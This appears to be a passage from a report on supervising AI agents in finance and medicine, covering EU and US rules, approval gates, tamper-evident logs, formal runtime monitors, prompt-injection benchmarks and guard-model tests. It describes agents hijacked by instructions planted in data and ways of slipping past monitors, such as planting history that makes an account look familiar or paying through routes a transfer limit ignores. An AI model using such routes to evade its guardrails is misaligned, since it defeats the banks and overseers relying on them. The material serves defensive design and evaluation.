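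In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A bank that installs a lending agent in November 2027 and later replaces its language model would have to work out whether the replacement is a significant change.

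The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own lending agent can be both.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, through measures that match its risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, with some exceptions for police and border work, so it does not require a bank to have two people approve a large loan.

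The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. It does not require tamper-evident logs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

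A guardrail vendor that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, so a bank that builds on NVIDIA's OpenShell or Microsoft's open-source toolkit can't count on getting such an agreement.

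### US rules, and guidance elsewhere

US banks have less guidance on AI agents. In April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the new guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage these systems. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) says supervisors can criticise a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. *SR 26-2 lands*, a post on the vendor blog Roval AI, quotes a footnote in the guidance that says a bank's own governance should determine the controls for excluded tools.

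The exclusions apply to some parts of a guardrail but not others. The guidance does not cover a policy engine, because plain rule-based software does not count as a model, or a model judge, because a judge is generative AI. But an anomaly detector that estimates the probability of an unsafe payment looks like the kind of statistical model the guidance does cover. A bank could therefore have federal guidance on validating one part of its guardrail and none on the agent itself. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

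US brokers are bound by Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. On agents, the report adds only guidance that firms may wish to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report also suggests that a firm using generative AI for supervision consider that model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A broker that buys a guardrail with a model judge therefore has a second AI system to supervise.

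The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a firm's obligations shift materially once its AI can act. But FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". Both can be right, because the same rule can require more supervision when a firm uses agents. Checking a sample of emails each month may be reasonable supervision of a broker who writes 20 a day, but not of an agent that sends thousands.

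In medicine, software that gives clinicians recommendations is exempt from US regulation as a medical device if it meets certain statutory conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance and decide at which points a person must approve its actions.

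### Risk tiers and approval gates

None of these texts requires a person to approve everything an agent does, and vendors offer risk tiers to decide which actions need approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and go ahead without a person.
- Notify actions carry medium risk and go ahead while an operator receives notice.
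- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's consent.

Read literally, this puts even a $20 payment in the top tier, because the bank may not get the money back. A bank would probably set a threshold and accept some small losses below it. The middle tier also needs care, because a notice sent after the payment has gone out is only monitoring.

Actions in the top tier go through an approval gate. In AWS's design, the reviewer receives a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the steps so far. The agent provides some of the justification for its own action, so the reviewer also needs facts from other sources, such as the date when the supplier's bank details last changed. The log records the reviewer's name and reasons and the time of the decision. These records come close to the evidence of oversight described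 in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the article, this evidence should include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves, and an organisational chart does not qualify.

If the reviewer does not answer in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. That default has to depend on the action. For a payment, it is normally to hold the money, but if an agent proposes an urgent call to a patient with chest pain, holding the call could be the most dangerous choice. FINRA advises firms to review the default settings of vendors' tools. One setting that warrants such a review is Copilot Studio's default of letting a tool call through after one second.

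### Separation of duties and the commit boundary

Separation of duties means the person who prepares an action cannot also approve it. In the supplier case, the clerk who changed the account number should not approve the payment. To enforce this, the guardrail has to compare the two identities, which AWS's rule for double approvals does not do.

A commit boundary applies a similar division to software. The agent can propose an action, but only a separate component can carry it out. Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes a strict version for work with legal, financial or clinical consequences. The agent's planner may request only high-level actions, such as a spending hold on one cost centre. An enforcer checks each request and, if it passes, changes the records itself. This prevents the agent from combining small permitted actions into a forbidden one.

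The facts also have to be current at execution. Suppose a reviewer approves a payment at 10:00, a clerk changes the supplier's account at 10:30 and the payment is due at 11:00. In Haryanto's design, the change makes the approved action stale, and the system must evaluate it again before the payment can go ahead. This works only if the final check and the payment happen as one indivisible step, since otherwise a record could change between them. Haryanto lists this among the details that still need analysis.

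### A hash chain with three entries

He and Yu's tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry stores the previous entry's hash. In a toy version, each record has a number, and an entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of that number and three times the previous hash. The chain starts from 11.

| Entry | Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes to pay $48,000 | 48 | 3 × 11 + 48 = 81 | 81 |
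| 2 | Reviewer 17 approves | 17 | 3 × 81 + 17 = 260 | 60 |
| 3 | Payment system sends $48,000 | 48 | 3 × 60 + 48 = 228 | 28 |

If somebody later changes the reviewer in entry 2 from 17 to 23, the hash of that entry becomes 66, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 60. An auditor who repeats the sums will find the mismatch. A two-digit hash is too short for real use, since changing the reviewer to 117 would also give 60. Real systems use much longer hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

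A forger who can rewrite the whole log can still defeat the chain. After changing the reviewer to 23, the forger puts 66 into entry 3 and recalculates its hash as 46, so every sum works again. Only somebody who had kept the old final hash, 28, would notice. Detecting that the last entry has been deleted also requires a saved copy of the final hash. The bank should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a party that cannot edit the log, such as an auditor, although this will not reveal actions that the guardrail never logged.

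TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a vendor's page, presents hash chains and digital signatures as part of complying with that article, though they go beyond what it requires. They would matter most in a dispute, when the bank has to convince an outsider that nobody edited the records.

### Policy versions and retention

A log entry should also record which version of the rules applied. If the bank lowered its approval threshold from $50,000 to $10,000 in June, an unreviewed payment of $48,000 would have been within the rules in May but not in July. An auditor can't tell whether the payment complied from an entry that reads only "allowed". FINRA similarly suggests that firms track which version of an AI model they used and when.

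Article 26's six-month retention rule covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A guardrail from another vendor may not be part of that system, so its approvals and refusals might fall outside the rule, even though an investigator would want them most. FINRA advises firms to arrange for vendors to return or destroy the firm's data when a contract ends, so a firm that changes guardrails should first export its evidence. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

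| Feature | Nearest rule or guidance | How far the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight must match the risk, but the article prescribes no tiers |
| Approval gate with a named reviewer | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; FINRA guidance | People must be able to override the system, but need not approve each action |
| Separation of duties | AI Act, Article 14 | Two people must confirm a result only in remote biometric identification |
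| Commit boundary | AI Act, Article 14; FINRA guidance | People must be able to stop the system, by whatever design |
| Policy versioning | FINRA guidance | A suggestion, and about model versions |
| Tamper-evident log | AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs, with no mention of tampering |
| Retention | AI Act, Article 26 | At least six months for logs under the deployer's control |

### A product for financial messages

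The startup ZeroDrift sells a service called Guard for Agents that checks an agent's messages before they reach customers. Gillin (2026) reports in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* that a customer imports its written policies and a small language model extracts rules from them. Staff can inspect the rules and choose which to enforce. The agent's software then sends each draft message to ZeroDrift, which charges one cent per check. The service reports any violation and its severity. It can also supply a compliant rewrite, recommend blocking the message or escalate it to a person.

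The features match several broker rules that FINRA says generative AI can affect. Blocking messages that guarantee a return helps with the rules on communications with the public. Escalation to a person supports the duty to supervise. The log helps with record-keeping by storing the original message, the rule it triggered, the action taken and the final text.

Each of these depends on how the firm sets up the product. ZeroDrift recommends a block, so the firm's own software has to hold the message back. Firms can also let the service handle violations without human review. If it changes "this fund will return 8%" to "this fund may return 8%", the sentence no longer promises a return, but the fund may still be wrong for the investor, and no supervisor has reviewed the message. The log fields Gillin lists do not include the rule version or a reviewer's name. Staff can switch rules on and off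 while an application is running, so a broker should ask whether the log records those changes.

### A design for financial and clinical mandates

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, must act in someone else's interest and within the authority they are given. Haryanto's design, which nobody has yet built or tested, turns that authority into a mandate that software can check. A responsible person writes the mandate, which states its purpose, firm limits, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and the person who decides anything outside its scope. The agent cannot create, change or revoke it.

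In Haryanto's financial example, an agent may recommend spending only if the company would still have enough cash to last at least six months. Suppose the company has $3 million and spends $400,000 a month more than it earns, so its cash will last 7.5 months. A hiring plan that costs another $120,000 a month would cut this to about 5.8 months and fail the check. If the agent assumes the new staff will bring in $70,000 a month, the figure rises to about 6.7 months and the plan passes.

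The enforcer's second stage is meant to catch that kind of assumption. A separate language model compares the proposal with the mandate's guidance, which in this example warns against optimistic forecasts when cash is tight. This stage can reject or escalate a proposal that passed the fixed limits, but it can't approve one that failed them. The fixed limits address the duty to stay within authority, while the duty to act in another's interest depends more on the second model's judgement, which is less reliable.

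Clinical triage is another of Haryanto's examples. A senior doctor could write a mandate to send patients to the right level of care without playing down warning signs. The agent might propose that a nurse call a patient back, citing the symptoms and records behind the proposal. If a clinician can check that evidence, citing it helps meet the US condition on independent review. But that condition concerns recommendations to health professionals, so it would not help an agent that advises patients directly.

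The paper is inconsistent on two points that matter for compliance. It describes a failed limit as a reason to refuse the action, but in its spending example a failed limit sends the case to the finance chief. It also requires the system to record each decision before showing a recommendation, but its sample algorithm shows the recommendation first. If the system crashed between those two steps, someone could act on an unrecorded recommendation.

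### Whether buying the product meets the duty

The argument that a purchase settles a company's legal duty would run like this:

1. The law requires human oversight, records and control over risky actions.
2. The product provides approval gates, logs and blocks.
3. A company that has these functions has oversight, records and control.
4. Therefore, buying the product meets the company's legal duty.

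The first premise is true of high-risk systems under the AI Act once the rules apply, but it leaves out much of what a deployer must do. An approval gate cannot train the overseers, give them authority, or decide whether the bank should suspend its lending agent. The company also remains responsible. FINRA expects firms to supervise the work they outsource, and Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's reading of a later FINRA post, concludes that financial institutions remain responsible even for highly autonomous tools.

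Even if the product does everything the second premise claims, the third premise is mistaken because a firm can have a function without using it well. A log can accurately record a decision that was wrong. The log of the fraudulent supplier payment, for example, could have an intact hash chain and show a valid invoice, a matching account and a prompt approval. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough even for Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and the way people exercise oversight. The article's wording doesn't require so broad a reading, but an entry that shows what the reviewer saw before approving would be much more useful than one that shows only a name and a time.

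An approval is also meaningless if the reviewer can't judge the case. In the supplier case, even a careful reviewer needs to see the recent account change and have the time and authority to hold the payment while phoning the firm. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. A later section covers experiments that test how well human reviewers catch errors.

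The argument is stronger where the law requires reasonable measures. A broker with a suitable guardrail has better evidence of a reasonably designed supervisory system than a broker without one. But Rule 3110 also requires the system to fit the firm's business, and a product left on its default settings is poor evidence of that.

Vendors can reply that nobody could supervise busy agents without such tools. If a bank's agents take 2,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing everything would take 100 hours a day, the work of more than 12 full-time staff. AWS recommends automatic filters that stop clear violations, so that people see only the ambiguous cases. If these make up 5% of actions, the reviews take five hours a day, and each reviewer has time to make a phone call.

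This reply is right about the workload, but it also means that nobody looks at most of the actions that go through. The company therefore has to check whether its filters and tiers are working, which it can do with the log. Suppose 1,900 actions a day go through without review and 1% of them are bad. If an employee examines 40 of them at random each day, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad action is about 33% on any day and about 87% over five days. The employee still has to recognise the bad action, and somebody at the bank needs the authority to change the rule that let it through.

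## What can be proved about a supervisory layer

A sample from the log can reveal a bad action that the guardrail let through, but a clean sample doesn't show that the guardrail would stop the next one. Anderson (1972) made a similar point in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complaining that when a test team tries and fails to break into a computer, the computer's security is still unknown. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of testing, as long as its assumptions hold, and for a bank the hard part is usually making them hold.

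### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who shared a computer with classified files. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It "must be tamper proof".
- It "must always be invoked".
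- It must be small enough for analysis and tests, "the completeness of which can be assured".

For a guardrail, this means that the agent can't alter it, no action can bypass it, and somebody can check that it works in every case. A system needs all three. Anderson's example of failure is a Honeywell computer whose hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. The hardware suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not cover every action. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because the operating system had at least 200,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely.

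A policy engine with a few dozen rules can be small enough to meet the third requirement, but a model judge can't, because nobody knows how to analyse or test a large language model completely. If a product contains both rules and a judge, any guarantee has to rest on the rules. By default, Copilot Studio runs a tool when the detection service is slow, which breaks the second requirement.

He and Yu prove a modern version for agents. Their theorem states that for every action the system executes at time *t*, there is a proposal *i* that passed the evaluation:

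E(i, s, P) = 1

The proof assumes that the evaluation always gives the same answer for the same input, that an approved proposal always leads to the same action, that every change to the system goes through one executor, and that the recorded context contains everything needed to judge the proposal. The result follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If the executor is the only way to change anything, and it runs only approved proposals, then nothing unapproved can run. He and Yu satisfy this assumption in practice by giving only the control layer the credentials to change the system.

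The theorem does not show that approved actions are safe. Their safety depends on the policy and on the fourth assumption, which fails easily. In the $48,000 supplier payment, the missing context was who had really sent the new account number, and no system at the bank had that information.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, which means that it meets three conditions. Write σ for a complete trajectory, σ[..i] for its first *i* steps, τσ for a partial trajectory τ followed by more steps σ, and OK(σ) for "σ complies". The conditions are:

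```
1.  A set of trajectories complies exactly when
    OK(σ) holds for every σ in the set.
2.  If OK(τ) is false, then OK(τσ) is false for every σ.
3.  If OK(σ) is false, then OK(σ[..i]) is false for some i.
```

Whether a trajectory violates the policy depends only on that trajectory, nothing that happens later can repair a violation, and every violation is evident after a finite number of steps.

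Some of the most important rules in regulated work do not meet these conditions. One example is the rule that a lending agent's decision must not depend on the applicant's ethnicity. Checking it requires knowing what the agent would have decided for an otherwise identical applicant of a different ethnicity, which is a different trajectory. Schneider makes the same argument about rules against leaking information. A guardrail can enforce a related rule, such as never giving the agent the ethnicity field, but a postcode may carry much of the same information.

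"The bank eventually pays every valid invoice" fails the third condition, since an unpaid invoice might always be paid tomorrow. "The bank pays every valid invoice within 30 days" passes all three, because on day 31 the violation is definite. But a guardrail that can only block actions still can't enforce this rule, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider uses this kind of time limit to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too. In a hospital, a guardrail could block a dangerous drug order, but it couldn't guarantee that a nurse calls a patient back within the hour. A product that can insert its own actions could pay the invoice on day 29, but someone would then have to supervise the guardrail as well.

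A product can also enforce a policy without being useful. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter policy enforces the looser one too, and the strictest policy permits nothing. A vendor could prove that its product prevents every unauthorised payment if the product blocked all payments, so a proof of safety has to come with evidence of how much useful work the product allows.

### Three transfers of $9,000

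A per-call rule depends only on the proposed action, while a history-dependent rule also depends on what came before. A monitor can enforce history-based access rules, as Basin (2012) notes. Schneider's simplest example is a two-state rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. That rule would have stopped the PDF theft in Proofpoint's scenario, but it would also block every legitimate email that an agent writes after opening a document.

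Money limits show the difference more usefully. Suppose a bank limits an agent to $10,000 per payment and $20,000 in any 24 hours. Let *a*ᵢ be the amount of the *i*-th transfer in the trajectory and *t*ᵢ its time. The limit per payment is a rule about one number:

aᵢ ≤ 10,000

The daily limit is a rule about a sum:

Σ { aⱼ : j ≤ i and tᵢ − 24 h < tⱼ ≤ tᵢ } ≤ 20,000, for every transfer i

The monitor keeps a list of the transfers it has allowed in the past 24 hours. When the agent proposes another, the monitor adds the new amount to the total and compares the result with $20,000.

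| Time | Proposed | Already sent in 24 h | New total | Payment limit | Daily limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 | Passes | Passes | Allow |
| Monday 11:00 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 | Passes | Passes | Allow |
| Monday 14:00 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $27,000 | Passes | Fails | Block |
| Tuesday 09:30 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 | Passes | Passes | Allow |

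A guardrail with only the per-payment rule would have allowed all three of Monday's transfers, totaling $27,000. The fourth transfer goes through because Monday's first transfer is no longer in the window and the blocked transfer never counted.

A short proof shows that the monitor works. The total starts at zero. A transfer goes ahead only if it leaves the total at or below $20,000, and between transfers the total can only fall, as old transfers leave the window. The total therefore never exceeds $20,000, regardless of what the agent tries or what anyone has told it to do.

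Small choices in the formula can let the agent exceed the limit. If the bank counted by calendar day, the agent could send $18,000 at 23:30 and another $18,000 an hour later. If the monitor stored only the amount and the account, three identical $9,000 transfers would be stored as one fact and the total would stay at $9,000, so each transfer needs its own number. To avoid the gaps in AWS's history rules, the monitor also has to count each transfer as soon as it approves it, and keep a single list covering every agent and session under the limit.

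### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much rules of this kind catch. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for stating what must have happened earlier, to which object and how long ago. They then used an existing program, MonPoly, to check recorded trajectories against the rules. Because no agent ran, the study measures whether a rule would have fired, but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

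Most of the recordings came from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo places agents in simulated workplaces, including a bank, with instructions planted in the data to hijack them. The main test used 6,680 attacked runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 123 harmless ones. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of calls in which every call but the last looks harmless.

The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The violation of the money rule looks like this, where ◆ means "at some earlier point":

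financial(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

The rules fired on 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded. They also fired on 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that at this rate the rules can pick out cases for human review but shouldn't block actions by themselves. In the banking tasks, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve paying people.

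Those figures provide little evidence about temporal logic. In AgentDojo, the agent receives one message from the user and then works alone. No run contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" has the same effect as "no payment". A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. Approvals are missing because of how researchers build attack collections. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of the recordings.

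One rule did make use of history. In two banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the money goes to an account from the transaction history, and in the attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in an email. The last call alone doesn't separate them. A rule that flags only payees missing from earlier account data does:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

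Compared with the general money rule, this change cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 runs, where alarms fell from 11 to 6. But across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

The payee rule would catch the $48,000 payment if "known" meant that the bank had paid the account before, but not if it meant that the account appeared in the altered supplier record. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by inserting text into the monitor's history that makes a strange account look familiar, which nearly always defeated the simple version of the rule. The researchers closed the gap they had tested, without reducing detection, by trusting only the results of lookups that the agent had actually made.

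The researchers also ran the STAC rules through three other programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all three flagged the same 347 attacks as MonPoly. The proof makes it very unlikely that the monitor misapplied the rules, but the monitor still missed the other 136 attacks because they ended in actions that the rules didn't cover.

None of the attack collections records real timestamps, so nobody could test a daily limit on them. The researchers tested timed rules on logs they had written themselves. This shows that the language can express such rules, but not how often the rules would help. They propose that every logged event carry 12 fields, including a time, an approval number, a session number and the source of the data. A bank that wants history-dependent rules should check whether its agents' logs contain these fields.

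### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Formal methods can also check what an agent says. AWS sells Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that compares a model's answer with a company's written policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which people then review and test. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into values for those variables, and the feature uses logic to check whether they fit the rules. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial agents, identifies the method as translation into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, which are programs that search for values that satisfy a set of conditions or prove that there are none.

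Suppose the bank's document says that payments above $50,000 need a second approval. The rule might become:

allowed ⇔ (amount ≤ 50,000 or second_approval)

An employee asks whether she can pay a $60,000 invoice that nobody else has approved, and the chatbot says yes. This translates to amount = 60,000, second_approval = false and allowed = true. These three statements cannot all be true under the rule, so the answer contradicts the policy. If the chatbot says no, the solver tests "yes" and finds it impossible, which proves that "no" follows from the rule. If the employee never mentions approvals, either answer could be right, and the check can report that the chatbot's answer depends on an unstated assumption.

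The solver's step is exact, so the errors come from translation. Suppose the employee had written "my manager is fine with it". The model has to set second_approval to true or false based on that sentence. If it wrongly sets it to true, the solver will produce a valid proof that the payment is allowed.

AWS gives customers several ways to find such errors. A report links each rule to its source sentence, customers can write test questions, and a check can flag a translation as ambiguous. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models to translate policy questions and answers into SMT-LIB more accurately. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which deals with medical devices, points out that written requirements usually have no correct formal version to compare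 a translation with. Its system therefore translates each requirement several times and looks for disagreements, which expose ambiguous wording. Agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct, since every attempt may share the same misreading.

AWS's claims for the product have changed. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" and said that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated "up to 99% accuracy" in an announcement aimed partly at finance, healthcare and law. The 2024 claim fits the solver, but a percentage is the right kind of claim for the whole product because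 a model does the translating.

It is less clear what the percentage measures. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The claim could mean any of the following:

- The check recognises 99% of correct answers, so 891 of the 900 pass. This leaves open how many of the 100 wrong answers also pass, and a check that passed everything would score 100%.
- Of the answers that pass, 99% are correct. If 891 correct answers pass, so do 9 wrong ones.
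- The check is right about 99% of all answers. It makes 10 mistakes, and all 10 could be wrong answers that pass.

The phrase "detecting correct responses" best fits the first reading, which is the least useful to a bank because a bank mainly needs to know how many wrong answers get through. "Up to" also means 99% is the best result, not the typical one. A customer should measure the share of wrong answers that pass, using its own policy and questions.

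A valid result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may find the statement that the student can submit late valid. The feature also doesn't protect against prompt injection. It only reports findings, so the customer's own software has to hold back an answer that fails.

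### Two layers that each miss 10%

Exact rules combine well. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a bank can add a monitor for the daily limit to one for the payment limit and rely on both. Guard models and model judges, which have error rates instead of guarantees, are harder to combine.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of bad actions, and an action gets through only if both miss it. The joint miss rate is:

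P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two layers each miss 100 of the same 1,000 bad actions. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10 of the 100 that the first missed, so 1% of bad actions get through. If both layers miss the same 100, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. If they have 50 misses in common, 5% get through, five times as many as under independence.

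It is a poor assumption that guardrails fail independently. Two judges built on the same model are likely to misread the same message. Even a policy engine and a judge, which work very differently, would both pass the $48,000 payment if the altered supplier record were their only evidence. An attacker makes joint failure more likely by trying different wordings until one gets past both layers. Layers are more likely to fail on different cases when they use different evidence, for example if one checks the invoice and the other requires a phone call to the supplier's old number.

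The bank has to run both layers on the same bad actions and count the ones that both miss, because it can't work out the joint miss rate from separate test results for each layer. The test needs a fair number of cases. If the true joint miss rate were 1%, a test with 300 bad actions would still have a 5% chance of finding no joint misses.

Adding a second layer can increase false alarms. If either layer can block an action, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their errors are independent.

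### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a guardrail enforces its policy doesn't show that the policy is right. The bank may have meant to limit each customer to $20,000 a day but written a rule that limits each account, so a customer with three accounts can send $60,000. Schneider describes the usual remedy, which is to work out what the formal rule implies in particular situations and compare the results with what people intended. This finds mistakes only in situations that somebody thinks to examine. A missing rule is harder to notice than a mistaken one, since there is nothing to examine.

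False inputs can defeat a correct policy. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical evacuation flight that must not carry weapons. The form's cargo field reads "cargo", and only the free-text description mentions ammunition, so a rule that checks the cargo field would clear the flight. The paper's design records the agent's calls in the software between the agent and its tools, so a hijacked agent can't misreport them. But a clerk or a supplier can still enter something false. The reference monitor has similar limits, because Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that nobody could tamper with its communications, and that the hardware worked.

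Finally, a proof covers only the actions that reach the enforcement point and match the rules. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that a rule against sending has to list every one. The daily limit has the same problem. If it counts only calls to a tool named "transfer", an agent that has spent its $20,000 could still issue a refund, schedule a payment for tomorrow or raise a standing order, and the monitor's total would not change.

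## What tests on labelled cases show

Guard models and model judges come without proofs, so buyers have to rely on measured error rates. Most published rates come from labelled tests, in which researchers collect a fixed set of cases, label the harmful ones, run the guardrail on every case and count its mistakes.

### How testers build and score a labelled test

Researchers write the cases themselves, reuse earlier collections or have a language model generate them. People then label each case as harmful or harmless. The guardrail receives the case without its label and returns a verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the testers have to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a flag.

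Comparing the verdicts with the labels gives the recall and the false positive rate. Many papers also report F1, which combines recall and precision in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guardrail with 90% recall and 50% precision has an F1 of 64%. If half the test cases are harmful, a guardrail that flags every case scores higher, at 67%. F1 depends on the share of harmful cases in the test, so F1 figures from different tests are hard to compare.

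Some cases are also hard to label. The right label for the $48,000 supplier payment depends on who sent the email about the new account, which the payment request does not show. Test builders often keep only clear cases, which makes their tests easier than the work the guardrail will do.

### BELLS-O

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest outside comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised guardrails, both commercial products and open guard models, and the others were general language models prompted to act as judges. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor.

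The systems were tested on content moderation, jailbreak detection and prompt-injection detection. In content moderation, they had to recognise harmful requests and harmful answers in categories such as cyberattacks, privacy and self-harm. The request set contains 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless items. In jailbreak detection, they had to recognise disguised harmful requests. The prompts came from the researchers' own set of 6,406 and three other collections.

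Waibl and colleagues report detection (recall), false positives, delay and cost separately and refuse to merge them into one score, because the best trade-off depends on the use. Their example is a guardrail that catches 95% of harmful cases but costs a dollar and takes three seconds per call, against one that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent in 100 milliseconds. A bank might want the first for large payments and the second for chat messages. These are some of the systems with the highest detection rates:

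| Job | System | Type | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| Harmful answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
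| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.019 |

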